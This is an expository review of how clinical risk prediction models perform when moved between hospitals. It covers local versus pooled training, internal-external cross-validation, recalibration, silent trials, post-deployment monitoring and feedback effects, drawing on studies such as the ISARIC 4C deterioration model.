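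The models predicted hospital admission, which is a doctor's decision, and this probably made the imported models look worse than they would for a biological outcome. The two children's hospitals admitted 19.1% and 7.9% of their patients. Two studies from 2026 support this explanation, and both start from MIMIC, the Boston intensive care data mentioned earlier.

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, moved models between Boston and a university hospital in Dresden. The c statistic fell by 0.06 to 0.12 for models predicting mortality. For models predicting a long stay, it fell by 0.15 to 0.20 when they were moved from Boston to Dresden, but much less in the other direction. Logistic regression usually had the smallest drop and neural networks the largest.

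*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mortality model from Boston had a c statistic of 0.83 in a database of many American hospitals and 0.87 in Bern, but 0.49, no better than chance, in Amsterdam. Retraining this model on local data gave the best results in every database, better than training a new one. A model that predicted discharge within 48 hours did poorly in all three new databases (0.55 to 0.65), where a new model trained on local data did at least as well as an adapted one. Death depends largely on the state of the patient's organs, while discharge also depends on free beds and local routines. The mortality model's scores are high because it used data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when the outcome is often fairly clear, so they don't show how well it would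 work as an early warning.

A hospital can also import a model with little loss of performance. According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), models built at single hospitals ranked patients by risk about as well at other hospitals, particularly after the researchers excluded heart surgery patients. But the predicted risks were liable to be wrong for some groups of patients.

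### Hospitals with too few patients

The strongest evidence against local models comes from heart surgery. Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, predicted kidney injury after surgery using records from 31 American hospitals. They trained models on 43,926 operations at 23 hospitals up to February 2020 and tested them on later patients. For any kidney injury, the average c statistic was 0.770 for models trained on one hospital's data and 0.856 for a single model trained on all the pooled data. The local model was not the best choice at any hospital. Five hospitals had too few cases to train their own model, but the pooled model's c statistic exceeded 0.80 at four of them.

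Hospitals that can't share records can use a federated approach, in which each hospital trains its own model and sends it to a central server, and a second model learns to combine all their predictions. This approach reached 0.826, and the local model beat it for any kidney injury at only one hospital. Four hospitals were enough to get about half the benefit of the full network.

Differences in patient numbers explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results and those from Dresden, where local models performed better. Bohlen and colleagues trained models on growing samples of Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 additional Boston patients. The Boston data stopped helping at about 500 local patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a more flexible additive model and 4,250 for gradient-boosted trees. Cao and colleagues also used gradient-boosted trees, with 426 inputs,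 and their hospitals averaged about 1,900 operations each. By the Dresden figures, most of those hospitals were too small for that method. A regression with a few well-chosen inputs might have narrowed the gap, but they did not try one.

The quality of the pooled data probably matters too. The heart surgery network maps every hospital's records to common definitions and defines kidney injury by a blood test. In the Dresden experiment, the outside patients all came from one foreign hospital, and they outnumbered the local patients by 13 to 1 at the point where tree-based models no longer needed the outside data. Cao and colleagues did not check calibration at each hospital, so some of their hospitals may still need to adjust the pooled model's predicted risks.

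A hospital with enough patients to train a model may still have too few to test it. Mortality in the two intensive care databases was 5.7% and 7.3%, so 500 patients would include only about 30 to 35 deaths. Steyerberg recommends at least 100 events for a test, which would require some 1,400 to 1,800 patients at these death rates.

Labelling the data can be another obstacle. When Rozova and colleagues trained their self-harm system only on the regional hospital's notes, it needed all six years from 2012 to 2017 to match the original performance. They estimated that labelling would take 6,320 hours, but at their rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, that is the time for all ten years of notes. Six years would take about 3,800 hours, which is still about two years of full-time work for one person.

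Cao and colleagues show that a hospital often should not train a model alone, but not that it needs to test one elsewhere. They judged each model by its performance on later patients at the hospital that would use it, which is the test Futoma and colleagues ask for. The case for local testing still stands even if the case for local training is weak.

### Objections to relying on one hospital

A model tested only at the hospital where it was developed can depend on signals created by that hospital's own practices. In their earlier work, Barak-Corren and colleagues found a hospital where an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission, because staff there included calcium in the routine tests for the sickest patients. At another, patients whose height had been measured were more likely to be admitted, because staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or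 had a severe eating disorder.

Neither signal is a problem if the model only forecasts how many beds the hospital will need tonight. Both become dangerous if doctors treat the output as an independent opinion on how ill a patient is, or if a nurse manager decides that every patient should be measured. Futoma and colleagues therefore want hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons. A drop in performance at another hospital can prompt that question, but investigators can also answer it with data from their own hospital. Badgeley and colleagues used X-rays from the hospital system where they developed their hip-fracture network to find out how much it relied on differences between scanners and departments.

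A model fitted under one policy may fail when the policy changes. Futoma and colleagues reply that hospital A should update its model if it ends antibiotic stewardship. This assumes that somebody there knows the model depends on the policy. A hospital is unlikely to overlook the end of a stewardship programme, but it could easily overlook a new analyser. Van Maurik and colleagues recommend that a clinician or nurse who knows the local records help extract the data, and that the team check for protocol changes.

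Another objection is that developers who test their own model can repeat their own mistakes. A model that uses diagnostic codes assigned after discharge would pass every test on its hospital's archive, including one on later years. Independent researchers might notice the error, but they can test the model at the hospital where doctors will use it. Testing the model live gives further protection, because those codes would be missing when the model needs them.

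The hardest objection to answer concerns patients whose hospitals have no suitable data. Developers build many models in university hospitals, although fewer than 5% of patients need such specialised care. Van Maurik and colleagues cite a review of cardiovascular models in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the intended population, and every study that reported its setting had used specialist or academic centres. General hospitals treat far more patients but seldom have structured data, partly because more than 70% of the information in their records is free text. If every hospital built and tested models only for its own patients, patients at hospitals without suitable data would get either no model or one that nobody had tested on people like them.

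Futoma and colleagues answer that hospital B can copy hospital A's method instead of its model. It would learn from hospital A how to prepare data and how to train, test and monitor a model of its own. Hospital C, a neighbouring specialist centre with very similar practices, might be able to use hospital A's model unchanged. Copying the method does little for a hospital with 300 relevant patients a year. Sharing data helps such a hospital more, but it depends on the generosity of others. In the heart surgery network, the largest hospitals contributed the most data and gained the least. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several hospitals of the kind the model is intended for can show whether it works at a new one.

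## What evidence does a model for many hospitals need?

A company that sells a model to hospitals across a country needs to know how well the model performs on average at hospitals that supplied no development data, and how much its performance varies between them. Tests at one hospital aren't enough. A developer with data from several hospitals can estimate both the average and the variation while building the model, using internal-external cross-validation.

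### Leaving out one site at a time

The method treats each hospital, general practice, region or earlier study as a site. Collins and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Build the model on the data from all sites. This is the version that doctors will use.
2. Leave out one site and repeat every modelling step on the others to build a temporary model.
3. Test the temporary model on the site left out, and calculate its c statistic and calibration there with confidence intervals.
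4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each site has served once as the test.
5. Combine the results by random-effects pooling.

Ordinary cross-validation can't replace internal-external cross-validation, because its random groups mix patients from every hospital. Each temporary model has already learned the practices of the hospitals its test patients come from. Collins and colleagues also prefer internal-external cross-validation to holding back a few hospitals as a test set, for the same reasons they advise against a random split.

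They illustrate it with the covid-19 model that Riley and colleagues used for their sample-size calculations, which predicts deterioration (breathing support, critical care or death). Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*. They had data on 74,944 patients admitted or first assessed between February and August 2020 at 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. They grouped the hospitals into nine National Health Service (NHS) regions, set aside London, with 8,239 patients, as a separate test, and left out each of the other eight regions in turn.

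| Measure | Ideal | Range over eight regions | Pooled average (95% confidence interval) | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c statistic | 1 | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.76 (0.75 to 0.77) | 0.77 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.95 to 1.06 | 0.99 (0.97 to 1.02) | 0.96 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.19 to 0.15 | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | 0.00 |

Calibration-in-the-large is the amount an analyst must add to every patient's log-odds to make the average predicted risk match the observed frequency. Scotland had one of the two lowest values (−0.19) and Wales the highest (0.15). A predicted risk of 40% therefore meant an actual risk of about 36% in Scotland and 44% in Wales. Over a broad range of thresholds, the model also had a higher net benefit in every region than 11 existing models and than treating everybody or nobody.

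Gupta and colleagues chose the 11 inputs using data from all eight regions and re-estimated only the weights each time they left a region out, so the choice of inputs was based partly on data from each test region. The resulting optimism is probably tiny with 66,705 patients, and results were similar in London, whose data were not used to choose the inputs.

Internal-external cross-validation can also help a developer choose how to build a model. Takada, Nijman and colleagues, in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, compared eight models of heart failure risk in 871,687 people from 225 general practices. The simplest model ranked patients almost as well as the others. Adding curved effects and interactions between inputs improved the calibration slope slightly, but it also made the O:E ratio vary more from practice to practice,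 which the averages alone would not have shown.

### From the sites tested to an unseen hospital

The confidence intervals in the table describe the average region. A region that took no part needs the wider prediction interval. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, calculated it by pretending that London had not yet tested the model. The c statistic in a new region should lie between 0.746 and 0.775, which is a very narrow range. Calibration-in-the-large should lie between −0.25 and 0.24, more than twice the width of the confidence interval. A predicted risk of 43% could then mean an actual risk anywhere from 37% to 49%. (Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe the measure as a difference between average risks, but one rival model in the original study has a value of 2.24, which is possible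 only in log-odds.)

This calculation assumes that the new region is a random draw from the same population of regions. Each region combines about 30 hospitals on average, so differences between neighbouring hospitals partly cancel out, and performance at a single hospital could be further from the average. Estimating how far would require leaving out one hospital at a time, and the average hospital in the study had only about 290 patients.

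Having few sites also widens the prediction interval, because the spread between sites is poorly known. The interval's multiplier grows from about 2.1 for 24 sites to 2.4 for eight and more than 3 for four. A developer with data from three or four hospitals can show that the model worked at each of them, but can hardly predict precisely how it will perform at the next one.

Leaving out sites shows only the effects of differences between those sites. All 260 hospitals were British, and they recorded patients on the same research form in the same months. The shared form removed many of the differences in measurement that occur when a model uses each hospital's own records. If all the sites use one records system, as the QRISK3 practices did, internal-external cross-validation can't show how the model performs with another.

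Later studies tested the 4C model beyond two of these limits. Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, followed 76,588 British patients in the second wave, from August 2020 to February 2021. More than half received steroids, which had become a standard treatment for patients on oxygen, and the share who deteriorated had fallen from 43% to 37%. The pooled c statistic was still 0.76 and the calibration slope was 1.00. Calibration-in-the-large ranged from −0.15 to 0.19 across regions, about as widely as before.

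A change of country had a larger effect. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* (Wirth, Goetschi and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 546 patients in a Zurich hospital, where 24% deteriorated. The c statistic was 0.78, but the model overestimated risk on average, with a calibration-in-the-large of −0.39, outside the range calculated from the British regions. The calibration slope was 1.30. The Swiss patients were younger and less ill, and many elderly patients had documents refusing intensive care. The hospital also lacked measurements of urea, one of the 11 inputs. Omitting urea lowers the predicted risks, so the complete model might have overestimated risk even more.

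Good performance on a large pooled dataset is also weak evidence that a model will work at each site within it. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models performed very well on independent data from many institutions but much worse at a single site, where models built by the same method on local data did well. Whether a child is moved to intensive care depends partly on local practice, as emergency admission does.

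### Does training on several hospitals help at a new one?

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested this with 311,400 intensive care stays from Amsterdam, Bern, Boston and a group of 208 American hospitals. (The final version appeared in 2024 as *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*.) They trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. When a model trained on one database was tested on another, its c statistic fell by up to 0.21. The largest drop was for a kidney injury model trained on the Amsterdam data and tested on the group of 208 hospitals.

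They then trained on three databases and tested on the fourth. The resulting networks did about as well as the best network trained on a single database, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a developer can't know in advance which single database will suit a new hospital best. The table compares these pooled networks with local networks, which were trained on data from the test database itself. It covers the databases where the local networks scored lowest and highest.

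| Outcome | Test database | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Bern | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death | Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | Bern | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis | American network | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |

In four of the six comparisons, the pooled network scored about 0.03 lower than the local one, but for kidney injury in Bern it scored 0.14 lower. Pooled networks also often overestimated risk at the new site.

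Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that an external validation include a model trained on the new hospital's own data, where there are enough patients, to show what performance was achievable there. A sepsis network trained on the American hospitals had a c statistic of 0.749 in those hospitals and 0.769 in Boston, but a network trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. Testing only the imported network would have shown no drop in performance and would not have revealed this difference of about 0.05.

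Other experiments support training on several sites. Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023), in *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, found that, with the same amount of training data, models trained on several cohorts can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on one. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that one model trained across American hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on each hospital's data. Cross-validation across many hospitals also gave a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones. The 2018 findings come from a single American database, in which a new hospital is likely to resemble some hospital in the training data.

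### Why more hospitals can matter more than more patients

*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, November 2026) helps to explain these results. It compares two ways of fitting a regression to data from several hospitals. Ordinary regression treats all patients as unrelated. A mixed-effects model assumes that each hospital deviates from the average and that these deviations follow a bell curve. For a hospital in the training data, the analyst can estimate the deviation and add it to the prediction. A new hospital's deviation is unknown, so the mixed-effects model sets it to zero and, like ordinary regression, predicts from the shared weights alone.

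Zhang and colleagues show that for a continuous outcome, such as length of stay, the expected squared error at a new hospital has three parts:

error = error in the shared weights + variance between hospitals + variance between patients

The last two parts are the same for both methods, so the mixed-effects model can help only by estimating the shared weights more precisely. It does this by accounting for the similarity among patients from the same hospital.

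In one set of their simulations, the variance between hospitals was 4 and the variance between patients was 1, so no model could have an expected error below 5 at a new hospital. The mixed-effects model had an error of 5.47 when trained on 200 patients from ten hospitals. Adding 800 patients from the same hospitals reduced it only to 5.45, while using 1,000 patients from 50 hospitals reduced it to 5.05. The number of hospitals mattered more because a model learns the average level of the outcome from the hospitals in its training data. With ten hospitals, that average has an error variance of about 4/10, or 0.4, however many patients each one contributes. With 50 hospitals, it is about 4/50, or 0.08.

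The gain from the mixed-effects model itself was smaller. With ten inputs and 200 patients, its error was about 3% lower than that of ordinary regression, and with 50 inputs it was about 17% lower. Zhang and colleagues then predicted length of stay in intensive care, training on 813 stays from ten American hospitals and testing on 626 stays from 20 others. The mixed-effects model reduced the error by 5%, but the team had chosen the hospitals with the most unusual lengths of stay, so a typical hospital would probably gain less.

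The mathematics does not carry over directly to yes-or-no outcomes. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which mixed-effects models for such outcomes were better calibrated at new centres than ordinary models, and other work in which the two types of model ranked patients at new centres about equally well. They also cite a review of 50 cardiovascular models from several centres, 39 of which ignored the grouping of patients by centre.

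### Is it worth dropping unstable inputs?

Developers who want a model to work at many hospitals often consider removing inputs that depend on local practice. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, did this with a model that screens emergency patients for covid-19 using blood tests and vital signs. They removed the type of oxygen equipment because hospitals coded it differently. They then had to remove oxygen saturation too, because the meaning of a 95% saturation depends on whether the patient is breathing room air or receiving a high flow of oxygen.

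Yang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy they lost by doing this. The 4C model suggests that oxygen inputs can be valuable, at least for predicting deterioration, because being on oxygen roughly doubles a patient's predicted odds when the other inputs are equal. Gupta and colleagues could keep the input because every hospital answered the same question on their form. Standardising an input preserves information that removing it would lose, but it creates extra work at each hospital.

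Pike's intensive care experiment comes closest to measuring how much accuracy a model loses without operational inputs. Leaving out observation patterns lowered the c statistic of models trained in Boston by about 0.006 there and did not lower it elsewhere. For models trained on many hospitals, leaving them out would have reduced accuracy at new hospitals too. The argument for dropping operational inputs is therefore strongest for a model trained at one hospital.

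Algorithms that automate the selection have not been a reliable substitute. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five training methods that favour relationships that hold in every training database. None consistently beat ordinary training. One raised the c statistic for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 in the other three databases. Bohlen and colleagues found that the relationships between inputs and outcomes were broadly consistent across their models, and that differences in how hospitals collect data caused the problematic inputs. They recommend simpler models and better data over more complex algorithms.

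Developers with data from several sites can test a doubtful input by running internal-external cross-validation with and without it, then comparing the average performance and the spread across the sites left out. An input that improves average performance slightly but makes calibration much less consistent across sites may not be worth keeping.

### One model or one for each hospital

A developer can give every hospital the same model or build a version for each. A single model needs only one set of documents, and a fault has to be corrected only once. Each new validation adds to the evidence for the same model, and hospitals with few patients benefit from the data of larger ones. However, the model's average predicted risk will be too high or too low at some hospitals, and it gives up the local information that Futoma and colleagues want to keep.

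Versions of a model tailored to each hospital can fit better, but each one must be set up and tested. According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, three Dutch hospitals use a model that predicts readmission to intensive care, each with a version based on its own data. Setting up a version is time-consuming and costly, and hospitals with little data may struggle to do it. If 5% of patients have the outcome, testing one version on 100 events takes 2,000 patients, so testing 50 versions takes 100,000. A good result for one version is only indirect evidence for the other 49.

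### Updating a model by degrees

Updating is a compromise in which every hospital starts from the same model and adjusts as much of it as its own data can support.

| Update | What changes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | One number | Average risk too high or too low |
| New intercept and slope | Two numbers | Also predictions that are too extreme or too moderate |
| Refitting | Every weight | Also inputs with the wrong local weight, and so the ranking of patients |
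| Retraining | Inputs, method and weights | Also missing or unsuitable inputs |

The intercept is the constant that a logistic model adds to its weighted inputs. Suppose it needs to be 0.7 lower to fit local data. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. Subtracting 0.7 gives −2.09, which is a risk of 1/(1 + e^2.09), or about 11%. The change roughly halves every patient's odds, so a risk of 50% becomes 33% and a risk of 2% becomes 1%. The c statistic doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order of risk.

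The analyst finds the new intercept by fitting a logistic regression to local patients, keeping the old log-odds as a fixed term and estimating only the constant. Wirth and colleagues did this in Zurich and lowered the intercept of the 4C model from 4.03 to 3.64, which turns a predicted risk of 40% into 31%. Estimating one number takes little data; with 100 events among 1,000 patients, the margin of error is roughly ±0.2.

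The next degree also corrects the spread:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a is the new intercept and b is the calibration slope in the local data. In Zurich b was 1.30, so the predictions were too close to the average, and changing the intercept alone could not fully correct them. This update doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk either, as long as b is positive.

Refitting a model can change how it ranks patients, but it brings back the risk of overfitting, so Wirth and colleagues decided against it. Without urea, the 4C model has 20 weights, and the hospital had 133 patients who deteriorated, fewer than seven for each weight. The researchers tried adding one new input, the ratio of two types of white blood cell. This seemed to improve calibration, but there was no evidence that it helped once they had corrected the intercept.

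The same approach can correct for changes over time. Collins and colleagues describe temporal recalibration, in which the developer estimates the weights from all years of data and the baseline risk from only the most recent years. This keeps the sample large while accounting for improvements in care.

Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network at each of four NHS hospital groups and set its alert threshold to find 85% of covid-19 cases. They then used each network at the other groups unchanged, with a new threshold, or after fine-tuning, which means further training in small steps on local patients. The table shows average results for the imported networks and, for comparison, results for a network trained only on local data.

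| Hospital group | c statistic, unchanged | c statistic, fine-tuned | c statistic, local | Cases found, unchanged | Cases found, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% |

The unchanged networks ranked patients nearly as well as the local ones but missed many more cases than intended in Portsmouth and Birmingham. Choosing a new threshold caught most of these cases. For a yes-or-no alert, a new threshold has the same effect as a new intercept, though any displayed risk would still be wrong. Fine-tuning on only half of the local training data closed part of the remaining gap. The Bedfordshire figures are based on 29 cases, too few to show which approach was best there.

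In the same study, a network trained on all four groups together did no better than the networks imported unchanged, and usually did worse, which conflicts with the results of the other experiments on pooled training. Data preparation may partly explain this. The researchers rescaled the combined training data as a whole but rescaled each test set by its own average and spread, so the pooled network's inputs were scaled differently in testing than in training.

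Developers can also test the updating procedure. Gupta and colleagues repeated their cross-validation with a new intercept for each region left out, and calibration improved slightly. This test is closer to what a new hospital will do, which is to adjust the model before using it. Since the same patients should not be used both to set the intercept and to evaluate the adjusted model, a stricter version would adjust the model on each site's earlier patients and test it on the later ones.

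## Should every hospital test a model itself, and how often?

Results from many hospitals give a range of performance to expect at a new one. Only data from the new hospital can show where in that range the model's performance there falls, and the hospital's patients and practice will keep changing after the first test. Youssef and colleagues therefore want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test afterwards. They propose this "recurring local validation" as a replacement for external validation. The idea comes from machine-learning operations, the engineering discipline of running models in industry, where teams routinely monitor a model after launch and retrain it when performance drops.

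They describe these steps:

1. Test the model on the hospital's historical records.
2. Run it in silent mode and compare its scores with what happens to the patients.
3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.
4. Put it into use and repeat the test at intervals.

A hospital without usable records can start by running the model in silent mode. Youssef and colleagues cite a general model of patient deterioration that a team adapted to covid-19 using small amounts of data from the first weeks of the pandemic. They don't say how often to repeat the test or how many patients it needs.

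They argue that researchers choose external datasets for their availability, and that one test cannot capture differences between places and years. They add that companies sell the same model across countries, so nobody can list its target populations in advance. Whether a model helps also depends on how each hospital's staff use its output. Finally, a model with operational inputs should not work equally well everywhere, and they would want to know how a readmission model could do as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto and Durham.

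### Insufficient or unnecessary?

The preprint of the proposal concludes that external validation is insufficient and "may not even be necessary or critical", especially for models with operational inputs. The letter that followed in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), repeats only the claim that it is insufficient, although the title still calls for replacement.

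There is strong evidence that hospitals should test models themselves. For example, a covid-19 model whose c statistic could plausibly be as low as 0.63 or as high as 0.87 at the next hospital needs a test there. Local tests could replace external ones only if they did everything that external tests do, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

Part of the disagreement is over the term "external validation". When a hospital buys a model and tests it on its own patients, the test is an external validation because the data come from a different source than the development data. Youssef and colleagues are really objecting to tests at hospitals where nobody plans to use the model, and the same objection motivates targeted validation.

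Results from other hospitals still help a hospital decide which models deserve a local trial. Epic's model for missed appointments, for example, did much worse in outside studies than the company had reported, and a hospital could reject it on that evidence without months of silent running. For three of Epic's models, Patel and colleagues found that the company's confidence interval lay entirely above the interval from the pooled external studies. A hospital that relied on the company's figures would test models it could have rejected using the external studies.

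Local tests can also be done badly, and outsiders can't find the mistakes if the tests aren't published. For example, an analyst would have greatly overrated the first Epic sepsis model by counting scores it gave after patients already had sepsis. Hospitals have little guidance on avoiding such errors. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how AI systems are checked after development, reports that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance for them exists.

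Validation methodologists ask for both kinds of evidence. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) call external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside its development setting, and say that researchers must repeat it as populations and care change. Van Calster is one of these methodologists, and Youssef and colleagues cite his paper against the phrase "validated prediction model" to support their own case. Both sides therefore agree that no test is final. They disagree about whether evidence from elsewhere is worth collecting first, and the methodologists have the better argument there.

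### What a silent trial looks like

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test of a length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. Researchers ran the model at every admission to the heart services from January to June 2024, stored its predictions where clinicians could not see them, and calculated its accuracy each month. There were 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. With 175 admissions, a monthly accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so two months could differ by nearly ten points through chance alone.

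Another trial found lower scores on live data than on archived data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the bowel or the lungs. The system detects present conditions and does not estimate risk, but the trial design would suit a risk model too. For three months in 2025, it processed 884 notes silently, and the researchers compared its output with human review. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.71 for lung inflammation to 0.81 for thyroid inflammation. The researchers attributed the drop from the retrospective test to changes in documentation and case mix. The system's severity grades matched the human reviewers' grades in 62% of notes.

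Youssef and colleagues say one advantage of local testing is that it takes account of how staff respond to a model. Silent mode can't do this because staff never see the scores. This part of the case for recurring local validation therefore applies only to checks after launch, which are harder to interpret.

### What to monitor after launch

A hospital can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs or the patients' outcomes. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, points out that each has a weakness. Changes in inputs and outputs are visible at once but may not affect accuracy, and accuracy can fall without them. Outcomes let the hospital measure accuracy directly but may arrive late or not at all.

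How soon a hospital can check a model's predictions depends on the outcome predicted. The hospital knows whether a patient died in hospital by the end of the stay, but has to wait 30 days after discharge to know about a 30-day readmission. For a ten-year risk such as QRISK3's, waiting for the full outcome is impractical. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one of interest, though the hospital then has to trust the correlation.

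Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests (Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). Their procedure first tests whether the data have changed since launch. If they have, another test asks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount, τ, which the hospital sets in advance as the smallest loss that matters clinically:

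M(launch) − M(now) > τ

Here M is the chosen measure, such as the c statistic. If the loss exceeds the tolerance τ, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects outcomes for them and recalibrates. The tolerance matters most in large hospitals, where a test for any change will eventually detect a trivial one.

One weakness of this order is that performance can fall without a detectable change in the inputs, for instance when a new treatment lowers everyone's risk. Dolin and colleagues allow for this by testing outcomes together with inputs at the first step, but then that step also has to wait for outcomes.

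A model's performance can appear to drift by chance when samples are small. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a covid-19 diagnostic model whose c statistic was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across shorter periods within that time. If each period included 100 patients with covid-19, sampling error alone could explain this variation.

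Frequent checking increases the risk of false alarms. A hospital that tests each month's patients separately at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. Testing at the 0.4% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting a real change then takes roughly 75% more events.

### How many months does it take?

The formula for the standard error of the O:E ratio, √((1 − φ)/O) on the logarithmic scale, shows how long a hospital has to wait. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error at the 5% level, the hospital needs the error to be about 2.8 standard errors in size (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for the number of observed events gives

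O = (1 − φ) × (2.8 / ln(O:E))²

Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome and the model predicts 12.5% on average. The O:E ratio is 0.8, its logarithm is −0.223, and the hospital needs 0.9 × (2.8/0.223)², or about 142 events, to detect this error. A hospital with 20 events a month would reach that number in about seven months. The table gives the waiting time for other errors and other hospitals.

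| Average predicted risk (true risk 10%) | Events needed | 5 events a month | 20 events a month | 100 events a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 636 | 127 months | 32 months | 6 months |
| 12.5% | 142 | 28 months | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 15% | 43 | 9 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |

These times do not include the delay before outcomes arrive. The wait is longer still if the hospital tolerates some error and wants evidence that the model exceeds that tolerance. For example, if the hospital tolerates the overprediction in the first row of the table and the true overprediction is that in the second row, it needs about 510 events instead of 142.

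How often a hospital should check a model therefore depends more on the number of events than on the time elapsed. At a hospital with five events a month, a monthly calibration report reveals little except gross errors. If ten such hospitals pooled their results, they would detect the error in the second row in about three months, provided it had a common cause, such as a new national treatment guideline. Pooling would not reveal a fault confined to one hospital.

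Hospitals can track the share of patients who trigger an alert without waiting for outcomes. If a model flagged 10% of patients in its silent run, 400 new patients are enough to estimate the current share to within 3 percentage points. A sudden jump usually means that the data changed, for example because a laboratory switched units. Hospitals should also test the model after any event likely to affect it, such as a software upgrade or a new analyser, without waiting for the next scheduled check.

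An alarm about a model's performance does not always call for retraining, because the right fix depends on the cause. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that researchers at the University Hospital of Bern logged the use of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, for three months and found failures that its users could not see. The hospital then stopped sending doctors alerts generated in the first hour after admission, but did not change the model. If the average predicted risk is wrong and the data feed is sound, a new intercept is the simplest update.

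### When a successful model looks wrong

All of these checks assume that the model doesn't affect outcomes, but a model that prompts effective treatment will seem to overestimate risk. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warning of septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. If fluids and hydrocortisone prevent the collapse, the warning counts as a false alarm.

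Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would have a complication without the model. The model alerts doctors to 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, and treatment prevents half of the 60 complications.

| | Silent mode | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 200 patients with an alert | 60 | 30 |
| Complications among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of complications preceded by an alert | 60% | 43% |
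| Share of alerts followed by a complication | 30% | 15% |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The model gives the same predictions in both columns, and 30 patients are better off in the second, yet every measure in the table is worse there. An analyst who trusted the O:E ratio would lower all the predicted risks, making them too low for the 800 patients without an alert. Some of the 200 patients with an alert would also fall below the alert threshold and lose the treatment that had protected them.

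Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) produced the same effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model and real patient records. They took untreated patients whom the model had flagged, marked a proportion of them as treated, and changed a proportion of the bad outcomes in that treated group to good ones. As both proportions rose towards 1, the c statistic dropped significantly, although the model had not changed. In a further simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated was enough to cause relative errors of about 40% in the observed share of events flagged and about 65% in the observed share of alerts that were correct.

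Retraining a model on data that its own use has altered can make it less accurate. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, summarises simulations based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. After a single retraining on such data, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model had come into use also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, and two models launched together each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

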